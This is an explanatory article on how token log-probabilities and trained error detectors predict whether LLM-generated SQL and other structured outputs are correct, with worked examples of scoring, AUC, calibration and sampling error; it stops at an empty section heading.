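# Token log-probabilities and learned error detectors as predictors of correctness in structured outputs

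## Token probabilities, structured outputs and error detectors

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and it computes a probability for each token before writing it. The logarithm of that probability is the token's log-probability, or logprob. A logprob of zero means the model was certain to write that token, and the further below zero the logprob is, the less likely the token was. Developers use logprobs as a sign of whether an output is right because the model computes them anyway.

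A predictor of correctness would be most useful for structured output, because programs often run such output before anyone has read it. Structured output is text that must follow a formal grammar or schema, such as an SQL database query, program code, JSON data or a tool call (an instruction from the model to other software). Much of the research concerns text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query.

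Researchers disagree about how well token probabilities predict correctness. They usually measure this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.53 for one probability score on SQL written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) reports 0.80 for another score on a different set of questions. Another approach is to train an error detector on past outputs already labelled right or wrong, with token probabilities as one of several inputs or not used at all.

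### How a model writes a query

Suppose a shop keeps a table called orders, with a column gross for the price before discounts and a column net for what the customer paid. The owner asks, "How much have customers paid us in total?" The model receives the question and the schema, which lists the tables and their columns. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After writing SELECT SUM( it might assign 0.60 to gross, 0.35 to net and 0.05 to all other tokens combined.

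In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's notation, each of these numbers is Pr(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), the probability of token t given the question x and all the tokens before t. The 0.60 means that the model will continue with "gross" six times in ten at this point, not that gross has a 60% chance of being the right column. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens, the closing bracket after "gross" gets a probability close to 1 whether or not "gross" was a mistake.

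A model doesn't always pick the most likely token. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes two settings that affect the choice. Temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Top-P limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set value. If tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-P is 0.5, the model chooses only between A and B. Studies use different settings. Bouchard and colleagues scored the query that the model wrote when it took the most likely token at every step. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, drew eight queries per question at a temperature of 0.7 and scored the most common one.

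### From token probabilities to one score

A query has many tokens and a user wants one number. Suppose the model answers the shop owner with SELECT SUM(gross) FROM orders, which makes seven tokens if each word and bracket counts as one. Let their probabilities be 0.99 for SELECT, 0.95 for SUM, 0.99 for the opening bracket, 0.60 for gross, 0.99 for the closing bracket, 0.99 for FROM and 0.98 for orders. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real query. With p₁ to pₙ as the probabilities of the n tokens, the four common scores are:

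| Score | Formula | Value for this query |
|---|---|---|
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.537 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.915 |
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.927 |
| Minimum | the lowest of p₁ … pₙ | 0.600 |

The product has the clearest meaning of the four, as it is the probability that the model writes exactly this query given this prompt. But it shrinks as a query grows. Seventy tokens at 0.99 each give a product of 0.495, which is lower than the score of the short query above, even though every token in the long query has a high probability. The geometric mean removes this effect and gives 0.99 for the long query. Bouchard and colleagues call it length-normalised sequence probability and prefer it to the product for that reason.

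A single low-probability token also affects some scores more than others. If the model had given "gross" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.60, the product would have risen from 0.54 to 0.89 and the minimum from 0.60 to 0.95. Both means would have risen only to 0.98, because they average that token with six high-probability tokens.

Programmers use logprobs because logarithms turn the product into a sum, and multiplying hundreds of small probabilities soon gives a number too small for a computer to store accurately. The average logprob of a query (−0.089 here) is the logarithm of the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so both scores rank queries the same way. Richardson's "mean sequence log-probability" is this average logprob, and is therefore equivalent to the geometric mean for ranking. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities can rank queries differently.

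Some scores also use the probabilities of tokens that the model did not write, so they can only be computed when the provider returns those tokens and their probabilities. The probability margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over all positions. At the column name in the example, the gap is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. Entropy scores measure how widely the model spread its probability over the top few candidates at each position. Bouchard and colleagues tested both kinds alongside the simpler scores.

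### Errors that a parser cannot catch

Unlike ordinary prose, structured outputs have a form that software can check. A parser rejects a query with a missing bracket, and the database rejects one that names a column it does not have. Ramachandran and Sarawagi assume that a database engine will filter out such invalid queries before anyone needs a confidence score. For JSON, software can enforce the form while the model generates it. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* documents a setting that restricts the model's output to a schema supplied by the developer.

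Errors of meaning pass all of these checks. Let the shop have three orders:

| order | gross | net |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 |

A shop owner asks what customers paid, and the query SELECT SUM(gross) FROM orders runs without an error and returns 230. That is the total at list prices, while the amount customers paid is SUM(net), or 200. The mistake is easy to miss because the query is valid SQL and 230 is a plausible figure for a shop of this size. A query can also run without an error but average where it should count, filter on the wrong condition or group rows at the wrong level. A tool call that books a room for a valid date in the wrong month is the same kind of mistake.

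Richardson tested whether a query that runs and returns rows is more likely to be correct. This signal had an AUC of 0.500, exactly chance, because wrong queries so often run and return rows too. A confidence score for structured output therefore has to detect the errors that remain after excluding queries that fail or return nothing. Structured output also leaves less room for partial credit than an essay does, because one wrong column makes the whole answer wrong.

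### Execution correctness, Spider and BIRD

To measure any predictor, researchers need to know which queries were right. Almost all of them use execution correctness, which counts a query as right if it returns the same result as a reference query that a person wrote for the same question. Differences in wording rightly don't matter, so `SELECT SUM(o.net) FROM orders AS o` can count as right even if the reference query never uses the abbreviation `o`.

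Comparing results can also mislabel a query. If none of the shop's orders had carried a discount, SUM(gross) and SUM(net) would have matched, and the wrong query would have been labeled "correct". Any mistake in the reference query also carries over into the labels. For programs in languages such as Python and Java, Bouchard and colleagues use unit tests instead of a reference result, and they acknowledge that a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

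Two public benchmarks supply most of the questions, databases and reference queries. Spider dates from 2018. BIRD, from 2023, is harder, and its databases come with data dictionaries and with notes of outside knowledge, called evidence, that help to interpret a question. Researchers take different portions of them and test different models:

| Study | Questions used | Databases | Share of queries correct |
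|---|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Sarawagi, Spider | 1,034 | 20 | 77.6% (GPT-4), 59.1% (CodeS) |
| Ramachandran and Sarawagi, BIRD | 1,534 | 11 | 43.1% (GPT-4), 19.6% (CodeS) |
| Richardson, Spider, multi-table questions only | 490 | 20 | 62.0% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Richardson, BIRD | 800 | 8 | 45.1% (GPT-4o-mini), 52.2% (GPT-4.1-mini) |

Two results "on Spider" can rest on different questions and on models of very different skill. Richardson left out the single-table questions, which tend to be the easy ones, and that alone can make a score look better or worse. CodeS is an open model built for SQL. The model that Ramachandran and Sarawagi call GPT-4 may be an older one, since the identifier they print beside the name is that of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

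### Detectors trained on labelled outputs

A trained detector learns which properties go with errors from outputs labeled correct or incorrect. A feature-based detector uses properties that a program can measure, such as the length of the query, the number of tables it joins or how closely its column names match the words of the question. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the language model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it generates the output.

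Richardson trained several detectors on 6,400 examples, each made up of a question, its evidence, the schema, a query and a label. That total equals eight sampled queries for each of 800 questions. Sampling several queries per question can reduce the work of labelling, because one reference query can be used to label every attempt at its question, though someone still has to write the 800 reference queries. One detector took the query's log-probability as an input, so log-probabilities and learned detectors can be combined.

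Two other methods serve as points of comparison throughout the literature. Self-consistency samples several outputs for the same request and uses their agreement as the score. A model judge is a language model that sees the request and the output and estimates whether the output is correct. What each method demands of its user differs a good deal:

| Method | Token probabilities | Labelled outputs | Schema | Extra model calls |
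|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob score | Yes | Only for calibration | No | None |
| Feature-based detector | Only as an optional feature | Yes | Usually | None, unless a feature needs them |
| Probe | No, but needs internal activations | Yes | No | None |
| Self-consistency | No | No | No | Several |
| Model judge | Optional | No | Usually | At least one |

A raw score from token log-probabilities can rank queries by risk without any labels. Reading the score as a probability requires calibration, meaning that about 70% of all queries scored 0.7 are correct. Calibration needs labelled queries, and Ramachandran and Sarawagi use a small set of them.

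A detector that uses self-consistency as a feature, as one of Richardson's does, also needs extra calls to generate the repeated samples. A judge's confidence may itself come from token probabilities. Richardson read the confidence of two OpenAI judges from the probabilities of their first token, YES or NO, but had to ask Anthropic's Claude to state a number from 0 to 100.

### Which providers return token probabilities

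A logprob score takes little extra computation only if the provider returns the logprobs, and by late 2026 the leading providers mostly did not return them for their strongest models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (November 2026 version), developers must remove the logprob options from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no such setting, which implies that they never return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, so developers can presumably get logprobs from them by turning reasoning off. Requesting structured output may also prevent a model from returning logprobs. In January 2026 a user reported on OpenAI's forum, in a thread headed *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that those two models returned an empty list of logprobs when the request imposed a JSON schema, although the older GPT-4.1 returned them. This is one user's experience with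 models that OpenAI has since replaced, but anyone planning to score JSON with logprobs should test whether current models do the same.

Google introduced logprobs for Gemini models but later withheld them from newer ones. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them on Google Cloud in July 2025. A year later J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. A reply in the thread said this was intended for all 3.X models. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, and Google Cloud's developer reference still listed the logprob parameters in September 2026, without specifying which models support them. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 supports logprobs. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* does not mention them, though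 it does say that the model ignores temperature and top-P.

Anthropic does not expose token logprobs at all, as Richardson noted in July 2026.

Models with downloadable weights are the exception, since whoever runs one can read its activations and every probability it computes. They can also supply token probabilities for text that a closed model wrote. Ramachandran and Sarawagi took queries written by GPT-4 and CodeS and computed token probabilities for them with other models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama. The resulting score measures how probable the query is under the second model, not the confidence of the model that wrote it. For closed models, published evidence on the model's own probabilities comes largely from systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which still returned them.

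## How AUC measures an error detector

Suppose a detector gives confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to three correct queries, and 0.85 and 0.5 to two wrong ones. Pairing each correct query with each wrong one gives six pairs. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the correct query has the higher score.

| Correct query's score | Against the wrong query at 0.85 | Against the wrong query at 0.5 |
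|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | In order | In order |
| 0.8 | Out of order | In order |
| 0.6 | Out of order | In order |

Four of the six pairs are in order, so the AUC is 0.67.

The name stands for "area under the curve", and the curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. To draw it, choose a threshold, flag every query that scores below it as a probable error, and work out two rates. The true positive rate is the share of wrong queries among those flagged out of all wrong queries, and the false positive rate is the same share for correct queries. Then raise the threshold and repeat:

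| Flag scores below | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.55 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.82 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.87 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.95 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The curve has a height of 1/2 for false positive rates from 0 to 2/3 and a height of 1 from 2/3 to 1. The area under it is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, which matches the result from counting pairs. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and pointed out that it holds for any distribution of scores.

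Their example was a reader who rated 109 CT scans on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. With only five ratings, many pairs tie, and each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. The reader's AUC was 0.893. A detector that gives every query the same score ties on every pair, so its AUC is exactly 0.5, which is also the average AUC of random scores.

An AUC below 0.5 means that wrong outputs tend to score higher than correct ones. Reversing the score turns an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70, but this helps only if the reversed direction also holds on new data. A value just below 0.5 is often due to chance. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, asked a language model to judge 660 runs of a customer-service agent and got an AUC of 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. The direction can also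 change between tasks. In the same study, failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks and slightly shorter on retail tasks, so run length had an AUC for detecting failures of 0.740 on airline tasks and 0.456 on retail tasks.

### Ranking and calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores in the example by ten would leave the AUC at 0.67, although a confidence of 0.09, read as a probability, is far too low for a correct query.

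Calibration, unlike AUC, depends on the actual values of the scores. A score s is calibrated if Pr(correct | s = p) = p for every value p. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, outputs are grouped into bins by score, and the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin is averaged across bins, weighted by the number of outputs in each. If 40 of 100 queries score about 0.9 but 70% of them are correct, while the other 60 score about 0.5 and half are correct, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. The ECE for the same scores can change with the choice of bins.

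Platt scaling is a standard way to repair poor calibration. It replaces each score s with

s′ = sigmoid(w₀ + w₁ · logit(s)),

where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) and the sigmoid function is its inverse. A small set of labelled outputs determines the two weights. With w₀ = −1 and w₁ = 0.5, the scores 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.52, 0.47, 0.42, 0.31 and 0.27. The values have changed a lot and the order has not, which is true for any positive w₁.

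In *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied Platt scaling to Llama 3.1 8B's own probabilities on Spider. The ECE fell from 0.416 to 0.044, while the AUC stayed at 0.712. They also tested a version of Platt scaling with extra inputs, which count how often each clause of the query appears in 20 other outputs for the same question. These inputs can change how the queries are ranked, and they raised the AUC to 0.748.

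Good calibration is not evidence of good ranking either. If 45% of queries are correct, a detector that scores every query 0.45 has an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.5. Conversely, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports a poorly calibrated model that ranked well. Its probabilities separated right from wrong exam answers with an AUC of 0.811, but it was so overconfident that its ECE was 0.331.

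Some studies report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It depends on ranking, calibration and how often the model is right. Liu and colleagues note that on BIRD, giving every output a confidence score equal to the model's accuracy yields a Brier score of 0.230 for one Llama model and 0.249 for another, so the two models' Brier scores aren't comparable.

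A good ranking is enough for someone who has time to check the riskiest tenth of all queries. Running a query unchecked whenever it has at least a 95% chance of being right also requires calibrated scores.

### From AUC to errors caught

AUC also averages over every possible threshold, but a user has to pick one. In *Node-Level Uncertainty Estimation in LLM-Generated SQL*, Hasson and Guo (2025) trained a detector on the individual parts of SQL queries. About 13% of the parts were wrong, and the detector's AUC was 0.77. This AUC doesn't show how many of the errors the detector would catch at any one threshold.

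Estimating the share of errors a detector catches at a given false-alarm rate from its AUC requires an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of correct and wrong items follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If the AUC is 0.77, their means are then √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.77) ≈ 1.04 standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the user accepts false alarms on 10% of correct items, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations from the mean of the correct items, which is 0.24 beyond the mean of the wrong ones. The detector then catches about 41% of the errors.

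Out of 1,000 items, 130 are wrong and 870 are correct. The detector flags 53 of the wrong items and 87 of the correct ones. Only 38% of the 140 items it flags are wrong, and it misses 77 errors.

Detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of errors at the same false positive rate. Consider two hypothetical detectors, both with an AUC of 0.75. Detector A scores half of the errors below every correct item and mixes the other half randomly with the correct items. Detector B scores half of the correct items above every error and mixes the other half randomly with the errors. At a 10% false positive rate, detector A catches 55% of errors and detector B catches 20%.

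AUC also does not show how rare errors are. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) stresses that its probabilistic meaning is the same at any error rate. This makes AUC convenient for comparing studies, but precision, the share of flags that are right, depends heavily on the error rate. With false alarms on 10% of good runs, the best single detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested would have a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. At the 1% failure rate, about 16 of every 17 flags would be false alarms.

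A precision-recall curve shows this effect directly by plotting precision against recall, another name for the true positive rate. Random flagging has a precision equal to the error rate, so the chance level for the area under this curve is 0.13 in the SQL example and 0.01 for a system that fails 1% of the time. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) divides the area by the error rate to compare models that fail at different rates.

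A risk-coverage curve suits systems that may decline to answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of outputs that the system accepts, and selective risk as the error rate among them. In the five-query example, accepting queries from the highest score down gives:

| Queries accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 0 |
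| 0.9, 0.85 | 40% | 1/2 |
| 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 60% | 1/3 |
| 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 | 80% | 1/4 |
| All five | 100% | 2/5 |

The area under this curve is the average of the five risks, 0.297, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.13 here, because accepting all five queries means accepting the two wrong answers. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore subtracts the perfect ranking's area, which leaves 0.167. It also sets a target risk, tunes the threshold to meet it and measures how far the actual risk on the test set is from the target. Of these measures, this last one is the most useful to an operator who has promised a 5% error rate.

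### Sampling error

An AUC from a few hundred queries is an estimate, and the uncertainty is larger than many readers would guess. Hanley and McNeil give its standard error. With A as the AUC, n₁ as the number of correct outputs and n₀ as the number of wrong ones,

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) }.

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen correct outputs both score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Q₂ is the probability that one correct output scores higher than two wrong ones. Readers who have only the published AUC can approximate them as Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

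If a test on 270 queries, 122 of them correct (45%), gives an AUC of 0.53, then Q₁ is 0.361, Q₂ is 0.367 and the standard error is about 0.035. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.46 to 0.60. The score could therefore be useless or weakly predictive. The interval rules out an AUC near 0.80 for the same model and the same kind of queries, so sampling error alone can't explain why published results range from chance to 0.80.

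The size of the smaller group limits the precision of an AUC estimate. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, used the formula to plan for 193 patients, with only 41 expected to recover rapidly. For an expected AUC of 0.75, the interval ran from 0.66 to 0.84. Testing an error detector on a text-to-SQL model that is nearly always right has the same problem, because the model produces few wrong queries.

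In *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, the approximation's results for forty drug-screening tests closely matched those of DeLong's method, which uses every individual score. DeLong's method can also compare two detectors tested on the same outputs. Their AUCs tend to vary together from sample to sample, so overlapping confidence intervals don't show that the detectors are equally good.

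These calculations assume independent observations, but parts of the same query are not independent. If the model misreads the question, it may choose the wrong table, columns and filter. Suppose each of the 270 queries had 20 parts. Entering all 5,400 parts into the formula would shrink the standard error from 0.035 to 0.008. But if all parts of a query were right or wrong together and had the same score, the extra parts would add no information.

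Medical researchers face the same problem when patients have several lesions. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification*, a 2026 review, warns that the Hanley–McNeil approximation may understate uncertainty in such data. One remedy, proposed in *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* (Miao, 2014), is to draw one observation at random from each patient, calculate the AUC, and repeat the procedure many times. For SQL, the equivalent is to draw one part per query. Several queries sampled for one question, like Richardson's eight, need the same care.

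### Groups with different error rates

A detector can have an AUC well above 0.5 without being able to tell right queries from wrong ones for the same database. Suppose a model writes 100 queries for a simple database and gets 90 right, then writes 100 for a complicated database and gets 50 right. A detector scores every query on the simple database 0.9 and every query on the complicated one 0.6. Its AUC over all 200 queries is about 0.74, but within each database all the scores tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

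Now pool the 200 queries. There are 140 correct and 60 wrong ones, which makes 8,400 pairs:

| Pairs | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on simple, wrong on complicated | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Correct on complicated, wrong on simple | 500 | 0 |
| Both on the same database (ties) | 3,400 | 1,700 |

The pooled AUC is 6,200 / 8,400 = 0.74.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

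AUC(pooled) = λ · AUC(within groups) + (1 − λ) · AUC(between groups),

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same group. In the example λ is 0.405, the AUC within groups is 0.5 and the AUC between them is 0.9, which again gives 0.74. If each group is a single question and the model answers every question once, no pair comes from the same question and λ is zero. A test of that design can't show whether a detector would pick the better of two queries for one question.

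Earlier researchers had reported that a probe could predict from a model's first few tokens whether it would solve a math problem. Bulut's close reconstruction of one such probe had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, but the AUC fell to 0.496 when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. A measure of problem difficulty that used nothing from the attempt itself reached an AUC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

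Token probabilities show a milder version of the same pattern. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four scores based on token probabilities, using five open models and a set of mathematics and science questions. All four scores were better at identifying which questions a model tended to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, their performance on the second task was close to chance.

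Whether this is a fault again depends on how the score is used. A company deciding which queries a person should check benefits from knowing that those on the complicated database fail more often. The same score is useless for choosing among several candidate queries for one question. If the company could have learned each database's error rate by tallying errors, the detector has added nothing. Bulut recommends reporting either the AUC within problems or a baseline that uses only the question.

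Pooling can also hide how well a score separates errors from correct outputs within each group, when the score runs higher in one group than in another for reasons unrelated to errors. A text-similarity score that Naagarajan and Streif tested had an AUC of 0.694 on airline tasks and 0.612 on retail tasks, but only 0.551 on the two together. In Hasson and Guo's study, by contrast, the pooled AUC of 0.77 is higher than the AUC for any type of query part they list separately. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) shows that one detector can have a higher AUC than another within every group and still have a lower AUC on the pooled data once the proportions of the groups change.

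### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

Hard questions tend to need long queries, and long queries have more places for errors. Any score that falls with length, such as the product of token probabilities, can therefore have an AUC above 0.5 without detecting specific mistakes.

Naagarajan and Streif measured how much of a detector's AUC could come from the length of the runs. Their agent was a Llama model that served simulated airline and retail customers, and 596 of its 660 runs failed. The detector compared the model's internal activations at each step with those from successful runs, and scored each run by its most unusual step. Its AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone and 0.716 for the number of steps alone. They then fitted a line that predicted the detector's score from the logarithm of transcript length. When they subtracted this prediction from each score,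 the AUC fell to 0.679.

So the detector captured some information beyond length, though less than the first figure suggests. The lower figure may understate the detector's performance if difficulty makes a run both longer and more likely to fail, because subtracting length then also removes real information about difficulty. But counting tokens takes almost no compute, and a detector that needs access to activations ought to predict errors better than a token count does.

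A different problem arises when length influences the labels as well. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight confidence scores under seven ways of marking answers to ordinary questions. Some of the marking methods measure word overlap with a reference answer. These favoured short answers, and under them answer length was competitive with proper confidence scores. When a language model marked the answers, length ranked last. Random label errors pull an AUC towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with the score can raise or lower it.

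Execution correctness is less prone to this bias, because query length doesn't affect how results are compared. But if wrong queries that happen to return the right result are more common among short, simple queries, the labels will inflate the AUC of any score that tends to be higher for short queries.

### Why an ideal detector can fall short of 1.0

An AUC of 1.0 requires every correct output to score higher than every wrong one. That may be impossible, because the information available to the detector doesn't always determine which outputs are right. Suppose the shop owner from the earlier example asks for "total sales". If half of the people writing reference queries would use SUM(gross) and half would use SUM(net), a detector that sees only the question, the schema and the query can do no better than give either answer a 50% chance of matching the reference.

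Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give a formula for the best AUC that any detector could reach. Let η be the probability that an output is correct given everything the detector can see, η′ the same probability for a second output drawn at random, and θ the overall share of correct outputs. Then

AUC* = 1 − E[min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / (2θ(1 − θ)),

where E is the average over random pairs of outputs. The term inside the average is the chance that the less promising output of the two is correct and the more promising one is wrong. No ranking can avoid those reversals.

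In the two-database example above, if a detector's only input is which database a query is for, η is 0.9 for half of the queries and 0.5 for the other half, and θ is 0.7. The average is then 0.11, and AUC* is 1 − 0.11 / 0.42 = 0.74. The crude detector with two scores already reached this limit. A detector that also takes the query as input can have a higher limit, because the query may show which of the uncertain cases are wrong.

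Mistakes in the labels also lower the highest AUC a detector can reach. By Ushio and colleagues' formula for random label noise, replacing 10% of the labels with random ones, while keeping the share of outputs labeled correct the same, would lower a perfect detector's AUC from 1 to 0.95.

Ushio and colleagues estimate the limit on real data using soft labels, which are probabilities such as the share of annotators who chose a label. An ordinary text-to-SQL test has only right-or-wrong labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between an AUC of 0.80 and 1.0 a better detector could close.

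## Why token probabilities can miss errors

A string's probability differs from its chance of being correct partly because the same query can be written in many ways. The model assigns separate probabilities to `SELECT SUM(net) FROM orders` and `select sum(o.net) from orders as o`, although they are equivalent.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define a model's confidence in a meaning k as the total probability of all the strings that express it:

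Pr(k | x) = Σ Pr(z | x), summed over every string z with meaning k.

If the model's probabilities were accurate, this sum would be the chance that k is the right answer. The probability of one string can be much lower. Suppose the model gives 0.2 to each of four equivalent spellings of a query for one question, 0.8 in total, and 0.5 to a query with only one likely spelling for another question. The first query has an 80% chance of being right and the second 50%, but string probability ranks the second higher.

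Equivalent strings also split probability within a single question. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that "computer" and "PC" divide the probability of one idea, so the most probable string may be a wrong answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this effect can't change the top answer to a multiple-choice question if all the unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two choices. The same arithmetic works for queries. If one query has 0.6, another has 0.1 and everything else has 0.3, the runner-up can reach at most 0.4 when equivalent strings are counted. But the leading query's total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, and AUC depends on how that total compares with the totals for other questions.

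In more than 650 experiments on maths and general knowledge, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text, were nearly always well calibrated if they answered without reasoning first. For each question, they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of answers in the largest group with how often that group was right. They suggest that a model with 70% confidence and 60% accuracy could lower its training loss by giving those answers less probability, and that training should already have found such an easy improvement. They proved only part of this argument, and none of the experiments used SQL.

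There is some direct evidence that equivalent spellings matter in SQL. Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, tested a syntax-aware score that adds up the probabilities of variants such as SELECT and select. AUC on BIRD fell by 3.8% when they stopped merging upper and lower case, by 1.2% when they stopped merging different orders of items in a list, and by 0.5% when they stopped merging synonyms such as != and <>.

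### Two queries in the wrong order

Token probabilities can rank a wrong query above a correct one. For example, two queries written for different questions might each have 20 tokens. The correct query has 18 tokens with probability 0.99 and two table aliases with probability 0.5 each, because the model could equally well have called the tables T1 and T2. The wrong query has 19 tokens with probability 0.99 and a wrong column with probability 0.7.

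| Score | Correct query | Wrong query |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.70 |

All four scores rank the wrong query higher. The aliases don't affect the result, but the probabilities don't reflect that. Adding the probabilities of the four possible alias combinations, about 0.21 each, would give the correct query a total of 0.83 and put it back ahead of the wrong query.

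Entezari Maleki and colleagues report a real case in which a wrong query had a higher mean token probability than a correct one. The correct query, which counted comments, had an arithmetic mean of 0.79, partly because its first token, SELECT, had a probability of only 0.200. The wrong query, about a user's posts, had a mean of 0.90. Their syntax-aware score reversed the order, giving 1.00 to the correct query and 0.85 to the wrong one. They chose these examples by hand, so the pair doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

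### Tokens that the grammar forces

Many tokens in a query are brackets, commas and keywords that the grammar almost fully determines. Their probabilities are near 1 whether the query is right or wrong, so including them in an average makes a low probability elsewhere harder to detect. If a wrong column name is a single token with probability 0.7 and the other 19 tokens are each at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.973. With 99 other tokens, it rises to 0.987.

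Dilution alone does not change the order of the scores. A 100-token query with no weak token would still rank higher, at 0.990. The order can change when other tokens vary for reasons unrelated to correctness. For example, one optional keyword at 0.5 lowers the score of a correct 100-token query to 0.983, below that of the wrong query. Means should therefore do worse than scores that use the weakest token or leave out uninformative ones, particularly for long queries.

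*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured an extreme case. A small model answered science questions using about 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so the average entropy of the whole text mostly reflected the reasoning. Removing the answer token changed that average by no more than 0.0005 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), although the answer token's entropy was 0.17 nats away from the average.

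In Entezari Maleki and colleagues' test on SQL, the most valuable step was to ignore tokens such as redundant brackets and the optional AS; without it, AUC fell by 5.7%. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that SQL's strict syntax may produce high token probabilities whether or not a query is right, and that this may be why token scores did worse on SQL than on Python. They did not test this hypothesis.

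### Errors that later tokens inherit

A mistake also changes which tokens are likely to come next. If a model writing a query picks the refunds table instead of the orders table, the column names from the refunds table can then have probabilities near 1, and only the table name may have a low probability. A score for the later parts of the query would then miss the error, although the product of all the token probabilities in the query would still include the table name's low probability.

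For SQL, the idea that later tokens hide an earlier mistake follows from how models generate text, but the size of the effect is conjecture. The closest evidence comes from maths and only partly supports the idea. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tracked the running average of token probabilities through a Llama model's solutions to school maths problems. The curves for right and wrong solutions overlapped at first. Later, the average tended to rise in solutions that reached the right answer and fall in the others, so the tokens after a mistake can carry some trace of it. A written solution leaves more room for such traces than the rest of an SQL query does.

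### Misreadings and missing clauses

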